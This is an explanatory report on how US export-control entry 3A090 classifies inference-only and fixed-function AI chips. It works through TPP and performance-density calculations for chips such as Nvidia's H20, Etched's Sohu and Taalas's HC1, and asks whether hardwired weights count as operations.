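# Inference-only and fixed-function AI chips under compute-based definitions of controlled chips

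## What are inference-only and fixed-function chips, and why does it matter whether a rule covers them?

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic that neural networks need, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, by running data through the model and computing corrections. Inference runs the trained model to produce outputs without changing the weights. An inference-only chip is designed and sold to run trained models. A fixed-function chip has circuits that can execute only one class of model, or one particular model.

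United States export rules for AI chips are a poor fit for both kinds, because they identify a controlled chip mainly by how much arithmetic it can do per second. Arithmetic speed is a fair guide to how fast a chip can train a model, but it is less reliable for judging how well a chip runs one, because of the way language models produce text.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, reading the model's weights from memory again at each step. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, analyzes a trillion-weight model on current Nvidia hardware in *Is a compute crunch coming?* and finds that prefill is limited by arithmetic speed and decode by memory speed.

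### Where a chip keeps its data

SRAM is the small, fast memory on the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. DRAM is the larger memory outside that die. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, distinguish two kinds of DRAM on Nvidia's products: high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a very wide connection to the processor, and the cheaper and slower GDDR found on most desktop graphics cards. HBM is dense because its DRAM dies are stacked. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory, has grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's datacentre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the size and bandwidth of their off-chip memory took more than three years to double.

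A designer can avoid slow reads from DRAM by keeping the whole model in SRAM, but SRAM takes up a lot of silicon. The American company Cerebras makes a processor 57 times the physical size of Nvidia's H100, and it holds 44 gigabytes of SRAM, according to Willison's *Cerebras Inference* (2024). The trillion-weight model in Epoch AI's example occupies 500 gigabytes even at four bits per weight, so it would fill about a dozen of those chips. *Frontier Inference Clusters* (2026), by the start-up Etched, says that chips relying on HBM cannot match SRAM for decode speed, while chips with only SRAM give up memory capacity and arithmetic performance. This trade-off is real, although Etched has a commercial interest in pointing it out because it sells a design that combines HBM and SRAM.

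### From general chips to single-model chips

Programmable graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's current GB300, are at the general-purpose end of the range. Programmers can use them to train or run almost any AI model, simulate the weather, or render images. Epoch AI estimates that the GB300 and its predecessor, the GB200, together supplied roughly 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

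A programmable AI accelerator omits graphics hardware and much of the hardware for scientific work to make room for more matrix arithmetic. The main example is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google uses to train and run its models. Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equalled that of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

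Inference accelerators have a narrower purpose, though they can still run many different models. According to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), Nvidia announced one in March 2026, the Groq 3 language processing unit, after paying a reported $20 billion for the start-up Groq's inference technology.

The circuits of a transformer-only chip limit it to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. In 2024 Etched announced such a chip, called Sohu. Etched said Sohu could not run the convolutional and recurrent networks common in older systems, or the protein-folding model AlphaFold 2. Analytics India Magazine's *Etched Takes a Risky Bet on Transformers to Topple NVIDIA* quotes Etched's chief executive contrasting Sohu with Nvidia's and Google's chips, which buyers can program for many kinds of model.

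Sohu is still the standard example, but only as a design. The description of Etched's product as a transformer-only chip is about two years out of date. Deutscher (2026), in *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*, reports that Etched later turned to accelerators for a variety of architectures. The company delivered its first rack to the trading firm Jane Street in July 2026. Its systems already run "non-transformer designs", according to its press release in StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation* (2026).

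The narrowest design builds one model's weights into the silicon. The HC1, from the Toronto start-up Taalas, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. Taalas says the chip measures 815 square millimetres, has 53 billion transistors and generates more than 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* describes it as a technology demonstrator. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. *AMD Buys Startup Taalas To Bake AI Models Straight Into Silicon* (Lilly, 2026) says the attraction is a way around the bandwidth and power limits of HBM.

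Each new model needs a new chip under this scheme, but Taalas says that only two of the chip's hundred or more layers change between models and that preparing a new version for manufacture takes about two months, according to CBINEWS. A second chip, the HC2, is meant for models with around 20 billion weights.

### Three meanings of "inference-only"

People use the phrase for three different claims, and a rule that confuses them will go wrong.

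One is that the maker markets the chip for inference. Etched, for example, sells its racks as inference systems. Such marketing indicates which customers the company wants and where its software effort has gone, but it doesn't establish what the circuits can do, and the company can change it quickly.

A chip may also be called inference-only because it trains models inefficiently. Training requires more than inference does. The chip has to run data forward through the model, keep the intermediate results, work backwards to find how each weight should change, and then apply the changes. For a large model, thousands of chips must also exchange their corrections continually. A chip with little memory, slow links to other chips or only very low-precision arithmetic will do all this badly. How much that matters depends on how inefficient the chip is and what else the buyer can get. A laboratory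 with unrestricted access to GPUs would never train on such a chip, but one that cannot buy GPUs might write the software and accept the inefficiency.

The strongest claim is that the chip physically cannot train a model. The HC1 comes close to this because its weights are part of the circuit and no program can rewrite them. However, CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) notes that the chip accepts low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Although the HC1 cannot train Llama, an owner could train an adapter on another machine and load it onto the chip to run an altered version of the model.

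Fixed function and inability to train are also separate properties. A chip that runs only transformers could in principle train them too, if its designers included circuits for the backward step. A regulator could not tell from the product's name whether they did, and would have to find out from engineering documents or tests.

### Why a rule needs a coverage definition

An export control list specifies the technical properties of goods that a company may not send to certain destinations without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the list. Entry 3A090 defines the controlled advanced computing chips. The chip controls use performance thresholds (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second,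 in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation.

Export licensing acts before the sale. Once a chip has left the country, the rule itself gives BIS no means of seeing where the chip goes or what its owner does with it, a gap that Ansari stresses. Proposals for governance features try to fill it. These are functions in the chip or its firmware that let someone verify or limit where or how it is used, and three come up most often:

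- Location verification lets an outside party check roughly where a chip is, for instance by timing its replies to servers at known places.
- Usage metering counts the operations a chip performs, so that its owner can report or prove how much computing took place.
- Remote licensing makes a chip stop or slow down unless it holds a current authorisation from the licensor.

They are at different stages of development. Ansari rates on-chip metering as still needing research, although the H100 already contains counters that engineers could adapt.

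A law that requires any of these features needs a coverage definition, which specifies the chips that must have them. Without one, the requirement would apply to every processor, including those in phones and washing machines. An obvious shortcut is to cite entry 3A090, because chip companies already classify their products against it, but the new law would then cover the same chips as the export rule. An inference chip below the arithmetic threshold would need neither an export licence nor the governance feature, while a single-model chip above it would need both, however little it can do. This became a political dispute with Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market with reduced arithmetic performance and fast memory.

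### How much computing goes to inference

A gap in the definition matters because inference uses a large share of AI computing, near half at the companies for which figures are available. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The year before, research and development took the larger share. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing for inference, which makes inference 40% of the total.

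Neither company is representative of AI computing worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of operational AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. The analyst firm Futurum estimates that inference made up 58.6% of spending on managed AI infrastructure in 2025, up from 26.1% in 2022. This is one firm's estimate of one market segment, so it deserves less weight than the company figures, though it points in the same direction.

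The division is also less clear than these percentages suggest. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* shows that the run that produces a finished model is only the last step in a long series of experiments. Some of that research computing is itself inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores, so Epoch AI treats it as inference-heavy. A figure of "half for inference" therefore understates how much the world's AI hardware is used to run models.

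How much of this work happens on specialised chips is harder to say, and depends on what counts as specialised. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a second-hand summary of Epoch AI's data, reports that Nvidia supplied over 60% of AI computing power, with Google and Amazon making up most of the rest. Epoch AI found that Google's own TPUs were enough to make it the largest single holder of AI computing power at the end of 2025. So a large minority of capacity already lies outside GPUs, but most of that share is in programmable accelerators that can also train models.

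There is no good public number for chips that only do inference. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data lists Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Huawei, Nvidia and Google but leaves out the start-ups, and it groups Amazon's inference chip, Inferentia, with its training chip, Trainium. The size of the start-ups' business suggests their share is small. Etched reports a little over $1 billion in customer contracts, whereas Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. In July, weeks before AMD agreed to buy Taalas, its chief executive, Lisa Su, said she expected GPUs to keep most of the market because they adapt to new models (Kwon 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*).

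In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that rates inference hardware by its memory and its links between chips as well as its arithmetic. On that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while Epoch AI's count of arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The issue deserves attention now because of that growth, and because a rule that measures chips by arithmetic alone would miss part of it. The legal question is whether the present definition covers inference-only and fixed-function chips, and the policy question is whether it should.

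## Where is the processing-performance line, and which inference chips are above it?

The main threshold in entry 3A090 is a TPP of 4,800, and any chip that reaches it is controlled, whatever its intended use. Whether a chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800 is controlled also depends on its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon. Most of the best-known inference chips are above one of these thresholds. The main exceptions are chips that Nvidia cut down for sale in China.

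### The current text

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the entry in full. Paragraph .a covers a chip that meets either of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

Paragraph .b covers less powerful chips, again on either of two conditions:

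- a TPP of 2,400 or more but less than 4,800, and a density of 1.6 or more but less than 5.92;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, and a density of 3.2 or more but less than 5.92.

The conditions overlap, so they are easier to use as a grid.

| Performance density | TPP below 1,600 | TPP 1,600 to below 2,400 | TPP 2,400 to below 4,800 | TPP 4,800 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.92 or more | outside | .a | .a | .a |
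| 3.2 to below 5.92 | outside | .b | .b | .a |
| 1.6 to below 3.2 | outside | outside | .b | .a |
| below 1.6 | outside | outside | outside | .a |

Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres are outside both paragraphs unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

The difference between the paragraphs matters most for exports to China. A data-centre chip in paragraph .a needs a licence. The exporter of a data-centre chip in paragraph .b can instead use an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) created. The exporter notifies BIS before the first shipment, and BIS has 25 days to review the notice and refuse. The exception does not cover military buyers. Both paragraphs include data-centre chips and differ in the performance of the chips they cover, but Tom's Hardware, in an account of Nvidia's Chinese products, mistakenly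 describes paragraph .a as the one for data-centre chips and paragraph .b as the one for other chips.

BIS has issued three relevant rules since it published this text, and none appears to have changed the numerical thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, changed how the agency reviews licence applications for some chips. Memory bandwidth is a factor only in that review, and the rule amended other parts of the regulations, not the control list. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed a date from April 13 to December 31 in a note to paragraph .a about the approval of chip designers.

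The November rule needs a closer look because it does amend the control list. In the summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the agency describes four changes:

- It requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries.
- It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.
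- It tightens the presumptions that chip factories and packaging companies must apply to their customers' designs.
- It repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan from January 2025 for worldwide licensing that BIS never enforced.

They include no new TPP or density figure. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists no new chip threshold either in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The 2023 thresholds therefore appear to still be in force in December 2026.

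The November rule also requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country, as Morrison Foerster explain. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of those chips. The new control applies only to items in 3A090 and the entries linked to it, so it doesn't cover chips below the 3A090 thresholds.

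### How BIS counts operations

The unit behind TPP is the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Running or training a neural network consists largely of such steps. BIS counts each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, because makers' data sheets do the same. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter calculates a TPP for each and adds them up. A data-sheet figure in TOPS or TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) normally includes the factor of two already, so multiplying it by the bit length gives the TPP. Doubling it again would give the H20 a TPP of 4,736 instead of 2,368.

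Bit length means the length of the numbers being multiplied, not the length of the running total of their products. If the two inputs differ in length, the longer one counts. A common way to run compressed models is to store the weights in 4 bits and multiply them by 16-bit values. Hardware that performs this multiplication directly is doing a 16-bit operation under the rule.

The formula multiplies by bit length so that a chip does not score higher just because it uses shorter numbers. Many chips perform about twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

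Some chips do not follow this pattern, and for them BIS uses the highest result. The first language processing unit from Groq, the start-up whose inference technology Nvidia later licensed, performs 750 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second but only 188 trillion 16-bit ones. Its TPP is therefore 6,000, based on the 8-bit figure, rather than about 3,000, based on the 16-bit figure. Developers use 8-bit integers mainly to run trained models and rely on longer or floating-point formats to train them, so this chip is above the main threshold because of its inference performance.

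BIS also calculates TPP from a chip's dense rate, meaning its speed when it skips no multiplications. Some chips can run faster by skipping multiplications by zero when a developer has set a fixed share of the weights to zero, and makers often advertise this sparse rate, which is typically double. Meta's second-generation MTIA chip performs 354 trillion 8-bit operations per second at the dense rate, which gives a TPP of 2,832. Its sparse rate of 708 trillion would give 5,664, above the main threshold.

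All of these are theoretical peaks, and BIS assumes that the peak is the highest value the maker claims in its product literature. A chip's TPP is the same even if it spends half its time waiting for data. An inference chip's decode speed depends on how fast it can read its memory, so TPP can greatly overstate or understate its useful performance.

### Why BIS added performance density

The original October 2022 controls had no density measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security added one a year later to stop buyers from replacing each restricted chip with several smaller ones that together matched its power.

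Suppose a maker splits a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and 800 square millimetres of silicon into two chips, each with half the TPP and half the silicon. Each new chip has a TPP of 3,000, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density is still 7.5, so it falls under paragraph .a. If 4,800 were the only threshold, a buyer could import the two chips and connect them.

The density test does not rule out the workaround completely. If the same chip is cut into quarters, each piece has a TPP of 1,500, and a chip below 1,600 is outside the entry at any density. But the test does force the buyer to use more pieces, which makes the system more expensive to build and harder to connect.

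A die of about 811 square millimetres, almost exactly the size of the H100's, has a density of 5.92 at a TPP of 4,800. The two conditions in paragraph .a therefore set the same limit for a chip that large, while the density condition is stricter for a smaller chip.

BIS calculates the area from the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, not from the whole package. These are the three-dimensional transistors that leading factories adopted at around the 16- and 14-nanometre generations. HBM stacks are excluded because they are memory dies, but SRAM counts because it is on the logic die. Filling half of a die with SRAM to speed up inference therefore gives it a lower performance density than using the same space for arithmetic. Disabled circuits also count because they still occupy silicon, which became important for the H20.

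### A purpose that the text does not mention

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained the 2023 thresholds in terms of training. It had learned that some chips outside the original controls were nearly as capable of training AI models, so it revised the parameters to cover them. It described the chips in paragraph .b as less powerful, but said a developer with enough resources could still use them to train large AI systems. Elsewhere in the rule, BIS mentioned China's deployment of AI models as a concern alongside their development, so it had not overlooked inference.

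Neither paragraph .a nor paragraph .b of the entry refers to training or inference, and no note exempts a chip because it can do only one of them. One note lists examples of chips that the entry includes, such as GPUs, tensor processing units, neural processors, in-memory processors, text processors and ASICs. A company that makes an inference-only ASIC therefore cannot remove it from the entry by proving that it cannot train models.

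In 2023 BIS asked the public how to narrow the parameters so that they would cover only chips of concern for training large AI systems. It also invited designs for hardware that would qualify for an exemption. Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI accelerators that could exchange data quickly with each other, but whose connection to anything outside the product was limited to one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The chips would authenticate each other with cryptographic signatures, and the keys would be kept in tamper-resistant hardware. An owner could train small or medium models on such a product but could not combine many of these products into a large training cluster.

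Such an exemption would have distinguished chips by what their owners could do with them, which TPP does not measure. The 2025 text of the entry does not include the exemption.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has since broadened its stated aim. Its November 2026 rule refers to preventing the use of computing power for "training or running" advanced models. Including inference in the aim makes it easier to justify covering inference-only chips. But it also makes it harder to justify using TPP as the only measure of performance, because the threshold was set with training in mind and arithmetic speed is a weaker guide to performance in inference than in training.

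### The H20, step by step

Nvidia's H20 shows how a maker can design a chip around these numbers. The think tank IFP describes it as a downgraded version of the H100's generation, made specifically to comply with the export rules. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists its peak speeds in several number formats, and each gives a TPP:

- 8-bit integers: 296 trillion operations × 8 = 2,368
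- 16-bit floating point: 148 trillion × 16 = 2,368
- 32-bit floating point: 44 trillion × 32 = 1,408
- 64-bit floating point: 1 trillion × 64 = 64

The highest is 2,368, so that is the H20's TPP.

Calculating density also requires the die area. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia cut the H20 down from GH100 silicon, the same die it uses in the H100. A draft table of Nvidia products by the Wikipedia editor SHJX gives that die's area as 814 square millimetres. A user's draft is weak evidence alone, but two other figures agree with it. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the H20's density as 2.9, which implies an area of about 817 square millimetres. Cerebras says its 46,225-square-millimetre processor is 57 times the size of the H100, which implies 811.

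The H20 has a density of 2.91 (2,368 divided by 814). This puts it well outside paragraph .a, which requires a TPP of 4,800 or a density of 5.92. It also meets neither condition in paragraph .b, because its TPP is below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2.

The chip's TPP is only 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. Another four trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a total of 300 trillion, would have brought it to 2,400. The chip would then have needed a performance density below 1.6 to stay outside the definition, but its density would have been 2.95.

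Nvidia reached this result partly by disabling circuits. The H20 has 41% fewer active cores than the top H100 configuration, by Wccftech's count. The disabled cores don't add to TPP but still take up die area, so both TPP and density fell.

Two smaller chips that Nvidia prepared for China at the same time stay outside the controls, the L20 because of its density and the L2 because of its TPP. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912, far below 2,400, and a die of 609 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 3.14. A TPP of about 1,950 on the same die would bring the density to the limit of 3.2. The L2 has a die of only 295 square millimetres and a density of 5.2, which would put it in paragraph .b if its TPP were 1,600 instead of 1,544. The research firm SemiAnalysis, which published details of all three chips before they went into mass production, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line"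 on peak performance and density.

The same arithmetic gives a general limit for any data-centre chip with a single logic die:

- With a die of up to 500 square millimetres, its TPP must be below 1,600.
- Between 500 and 750 square millimetres, its TPP must be below 3.2 times the area.
- Above 750 square millimetres, its TPP must be below 2,400.

A chip with a performance density below 1.6 needs more than 1,500 square millimetres of logic to exceed a processing performance of 2,400. Standard lithography machines cannot print a single die much larger than 858 square millimetres, so the chip would need more than one die in its package. Avoiding a licence this way would be expensive, because the maker would use about two full-size dies to provide some 15% of one H100's arithmetic.

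### Ten inference chips

The table applies the formulas to ten chips that their makers sell or use mainly for inference, or that Nvidia offered in China as reduced data-centre products. Except for the H20, the figures are rounded from the makers' published or announced specifications, and the Cerebras row includes an estimate. Bandwidth is for DRAM, including HBM, unless marked as SRAM.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Result |
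|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 | outside |
| Nvidia L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | 0.86 | outside |
| Nvidia L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | 0.3 | outside |
| Meta MTIA v2 | 2,832 | 421 | 6.7 | 0.2 | .a, on density |
| AWS Inferentia2 | 3,040 | unknown | unknown | 0.82 | .a or .b, depending on area |
| Groq LPU (first generation) | 6,000 | 725 | 8.3 | 80 (SRAM) | .a, on TPP |
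| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | unknown | unknown | 1.6 | .a, on TPP |
| Google Ironwood TPU | 36,900 | unknown | unknown | 7.4 | .a, on TPP |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | about 40,000 | unknown | unknown | 7 | .a, on TPP |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | about 250,000 | 46,225 | 5.4 | 21,000 (SRAM) | .a, on TPP |

Half of the chips are in paragraph .a on TPP alone, so the missing die areas in that group do not affect the result. Their designs are quite different. Google's and Microsoft's chips have high arithmetic throughput and a lot of HBM. Huawei describes the 950PR as a chip for prefill and recommendation systems. Groq and Cerebras put their memory on the logic die. Cerebras advertises a 16-bit rate of 125,000 trillion operations per second, which assumes sparsity, so the table estimates the dense rate as an eighth of that. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the classification.

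Meta's MTIA v2 is the clearest example of a chip that the density test puts under the stricter controls. Its TPP is slightly higher than the H20's and well below 4,800, but its die is about half the size. If Meta had spread the same circuits over 500 square millimetres, the density would have been 5.7 and the chip would have fallen under the less strict paragraph .b. This compact chip for running recommendation models is therefore controlled more strictly, although it is no better for training than a larger chip with the same TPP.

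At a TPP of 3,040, Amazon's Inferentia2 is in paragraph .a if its logic dies total less than about 514 square millimetres and in paragraph .b if they are larger. It would need 1,900 square millimetres of logic to fall outside both paragraphs, which is more than the combined area of two of the largest dies a factory can make. An exporter without the exact area can be confident that the chip is in the entry, but cannot tell whether it qualifies for the notification procedure.

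Only the three Nvidia chips in the table fall outside the definition. They are general-purpose GPUs with reduced arithmetic rates, and their owners can program them to train models, within the limits of their speed. All the chips in the table designed specifically for inference fall inside the definition. It does not favour inference-only chips as such, because it excludes data-centre chips for having a low arithmetic rate, which a general-purpose GPU can also have.

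Several of these companies build chips mainly for themselves, but the classification still affects them because a company that ships its own hardware to its data centre abroad is exporting it. BIS exempts chips sent to the five countries it added in November 2026 if the receiving company has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files certain reports. Google can therefore send TPUs to its own facility in Malaysia without a licence if it files those reports. A supplier selling a comparable chip to a Malaysian operator would need a licence.

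More inference chips will probably cross the line as they improve, because the thresholds are fixed. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the arithmetic performance of Nvidia's data-centre products has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a chip with a TPP of 1,000 would have a successor above 4,800 in a little over three years. BIS wrote the exclusion for chips outside data centres partly so that the thresholds would not catch more and more consumer products over time. It included no similar protection for inference chips in data centres.

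Memory bandwidth does not affect any result in the table. The H20 reads its memory about 20 times as fast as the MTIA v2 reads its DRAM, yet the H20 is outside the entry and the MTIA v2 is in its stricter paragraph. The H100 and H200, both above the line, have the same TPP because they use the same GH100 die, but the H200 has more and faster HBM and is better at inference, as IFP explains. IFP puts both chips at almost ten times the current TPP thresholds, which is correct for the lower threshold of 1,600, but they are only about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

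Paragraph .c of the entry does include a bandwidth measure, but only for HBM as a separate product. It covers memory with a bandwidth above two gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package. BIS excludes HBM packaged with a processor if the combined product's main function is processing. Paragraph .c would therefore cover fast memory stacks that a Chinese company wanted to buy on their own, while the same kind of memory could leave the United States on an H20 without coming under any paragraph of 3A090.

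## How does the definition treat a chip that can run only transformers, or only one model?

Entry 3A090 does not exempt chips with inflexible circuits. A transformer-only chip's TPP is calculated with the same formula as a GPU's, and a powerful one easily meets the criteria in paragraph .a. A single-model chip is harder to classify because its weights are constants in the circuit, and the formula does not specify whether multiplying by a constant counts as an operation. Taalas's HC1 falls below the thresholds when judged by its advertised speed, but that speed does not show the chip's peak arithmetic rate. A separate rule for chip factories presumes that the HC1 is a controlled chip unless its designer attests otherwise.

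### What the two designs give up and gain

Etched limited Sohu to transformers, but an owner could have loaded new weights into it. The chip would therefore have stayed useful when a better transformer came out, but not if developers had moved to another architecture. The restriction let Etched leave out much of the control circuitry that lets a GPU run arbitrary programs and use the space for arithmetic. In 2024 the company claimed that a server with eight Sohu chips would process more than 500,000 tokens per second on a Llama model with 70 billion weights. No customer had received the chip then, and Etched has since moved to broader designs.

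The claim is still enough to classify the design. A model needs about two operations per weight for each token, so the server would perform about 70,000 trillion operations per second, or 8,750 trillion per chip. At 8 bits, each chip would have a TPP of 70,000, almost fifteen times the 4,800 threshold, and it would exceed the threshold even with one-bit arithmetic. Sohu's restriction to transformers does not change this, because a transformer-only chip still reads weights from memory and multiplies them in ordinary arithmetic units.

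The HC1 gives up much more, because its owner cannot replace the model. In exchange, it avoids the main delay in decode. The chip never has to fetch weights from HBM, as SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) explains. A conventional chip that stored the same model at 4 bits per weight would read 4 gigabytes for every token. To serve one user at 17,000 tokens per second, it would need 68 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, 17 times that of Nvidia's H20.

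According to The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, Cerebras reaches about 2,000 tokens per second per user on the same model and Groq about 600, so the HC1 is much faster than even other specialised inference hardware. But the HC1 loses some output quality, which BestHub, a weak source on technical details, attributes to a custom format of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers.

The HC1 is still a demonstrator, but larger products may follow. AMD (2026) plans to use Taalas's technology in its own accelerators and build systems that combine it with AMD's Instinct GPUs. AMD's purchase of Taalas still needed regulatory approval when it was announced in August.

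### From computational units to multiply-accumulates

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090. The agency cited AI surveillance and faster military decision-making among its reasons, and both are uses of trained models. The purpose of the controls therefore covered chips that can only run a model from the start.

The original entry also addressed fixed circuits more directly than the current one. It had one test for processors that execute machine instructions and another for what it called primitive computational units, a broad category that included artificial neurons and multiply-accumulate circuits. The definition mentioned modifiable weights but did not require them. The drafters seem to have wanted to cover hardware that runs no program in the usual sense.

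The 2022 controls would probably have excluded a chip like the HC1 for a different reason. They applied only to chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and BestHub reports that Taalas left out high-speed connections to simplify the design.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection requirement and replaced the separate tests with TPP. The current formula counts multiply-accumulate operations in a chip's "digital processing units" and does not mention instructions, programs or modifiable weights. The change made the rule simpler to apply to a GPU, but it removed the wording that had dealt with fixed weights.

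### Does multiplying by a constant count?

In an ordinary chip, a multiplier can multiply any two numbers, typically a weight and an activation (a value that the model computes while it runs). When the weight never changes, a designer can replace the multiplier with a much smaller circuit. To multiply a binary number by two, the circuit shifts the digits one place, which needs only wires. To multiply by five, it shifts the number two places and adds the original. A weight of zero needs no circuit.

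Designers can also share work between weights. A 3-bit weight has only eight possible values, so a circuit can calculate an activation's eight possible products once and wire the right one to each place that needs it. If 4,096 weights apply to that activation, the circuit performs at most eight multiplications instead of 4,096, but it still has to do nearly all of the additions.

There is a good textual argument for counting all 4,096. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the operation by its mathematics, D = A × B + C, without specifying a type of circuit or requiring that B can change. The entry's list of covered chips includes ASICs and in-memory processors, so unusual hardware is plainly covered. BIS also bases TPP on dense processing, so skipping zeros doesn't lower it. And the chip gives the same answers as a GPU running the same compressed model, which is what matters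 to someone worried about how a buyer will use them.

The opposing argument starts from the bit-length rule, which refers to the "inputs to the multiply operation". A constant in the wiring is arguably not an input, because nothing supplies it to the circuit while the chip runs. An exporter could add that BIS asks for the peak rate of a processing unit, and that a circuit with no multiplier has no multiplication rate. BIS once had wording for units without modifiable weights and removed it, which slightly supports this argument. The HC1's arithmetic also can't be used to run another model, so the chip is less useful than a GPU with the same TPP.

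The first reading is stronger. BIS defined a computation, and any circuit that produces A × B + C performs it. If constants did not count, a company could also remove almost any model's arithmetic from TPP, however capable the model, by building the weights into silicon. But the entry and its technical notes do not explicitly settle the question. A company that needs certainty can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

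Even the narrower reading would not reduce the HC1's TPP to zero. A transformer's attention step compares the current token with earlier ones by multiplying activations with each other, and activations are not constants. For Llama 3.1 8B with about 1,500 tokens of text, attention takes about 0.8 billion operations per token. At the HC1's speed, that gives a TPP of roughly 100 at 8 bits. Any adapters loaded onto the chip add a little more, because their weights can change.

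### The HC1's TPP

If constants do count, the published speed gives a rough estimate of the chip's operations per second. Eight billion weights at two operations each come to 16 billion operations per token. At 17,000 tokens per second, that is 272 trillion operations per second. This estimate leaves out attention and wrongly includes the table that converts tokens into numbers, which the model looks up instead of multiplying. Each error is about 5% or 6%, and they nearly cancel.

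The bit length is less certain. BIS uses the longer of the two inputs, so an operation on 3-bit weights and 8-bit activations counts as 8-bit. The table shows the result for several bit lengths, using the HC1's die area of 815 square millimetres. The last two columns give the peak rate at which the chip would fall under each paragraph, as a multiple of the observed rate.

| Longer input | TPP | Density | Result at observed speed | Enters .b at | Enters .a at |
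|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1,088 | 1.3 | outside | 2.2 times | 4.4 times |
| 6 bits | 1,632 | 2.0 | outside | 1.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 bits | 2,176 | 2.7 | outside | 1.1 times | 2.2 times |
| 16 bits | 4,352 | 5.3 | .b | already inside | 1.1 times |

At 4 or 8 bits, then, the HC1's observed speed puts it outside the definition. But BIS asks for the theoretical peak, which could be higher than the observed speed. At 8 bits the margin is about 10%. If the chip was running at 90% of its peak arithmetic rate when Taalas measured it, its TPP would be about 2,418 and it would fall under paragraph .b.

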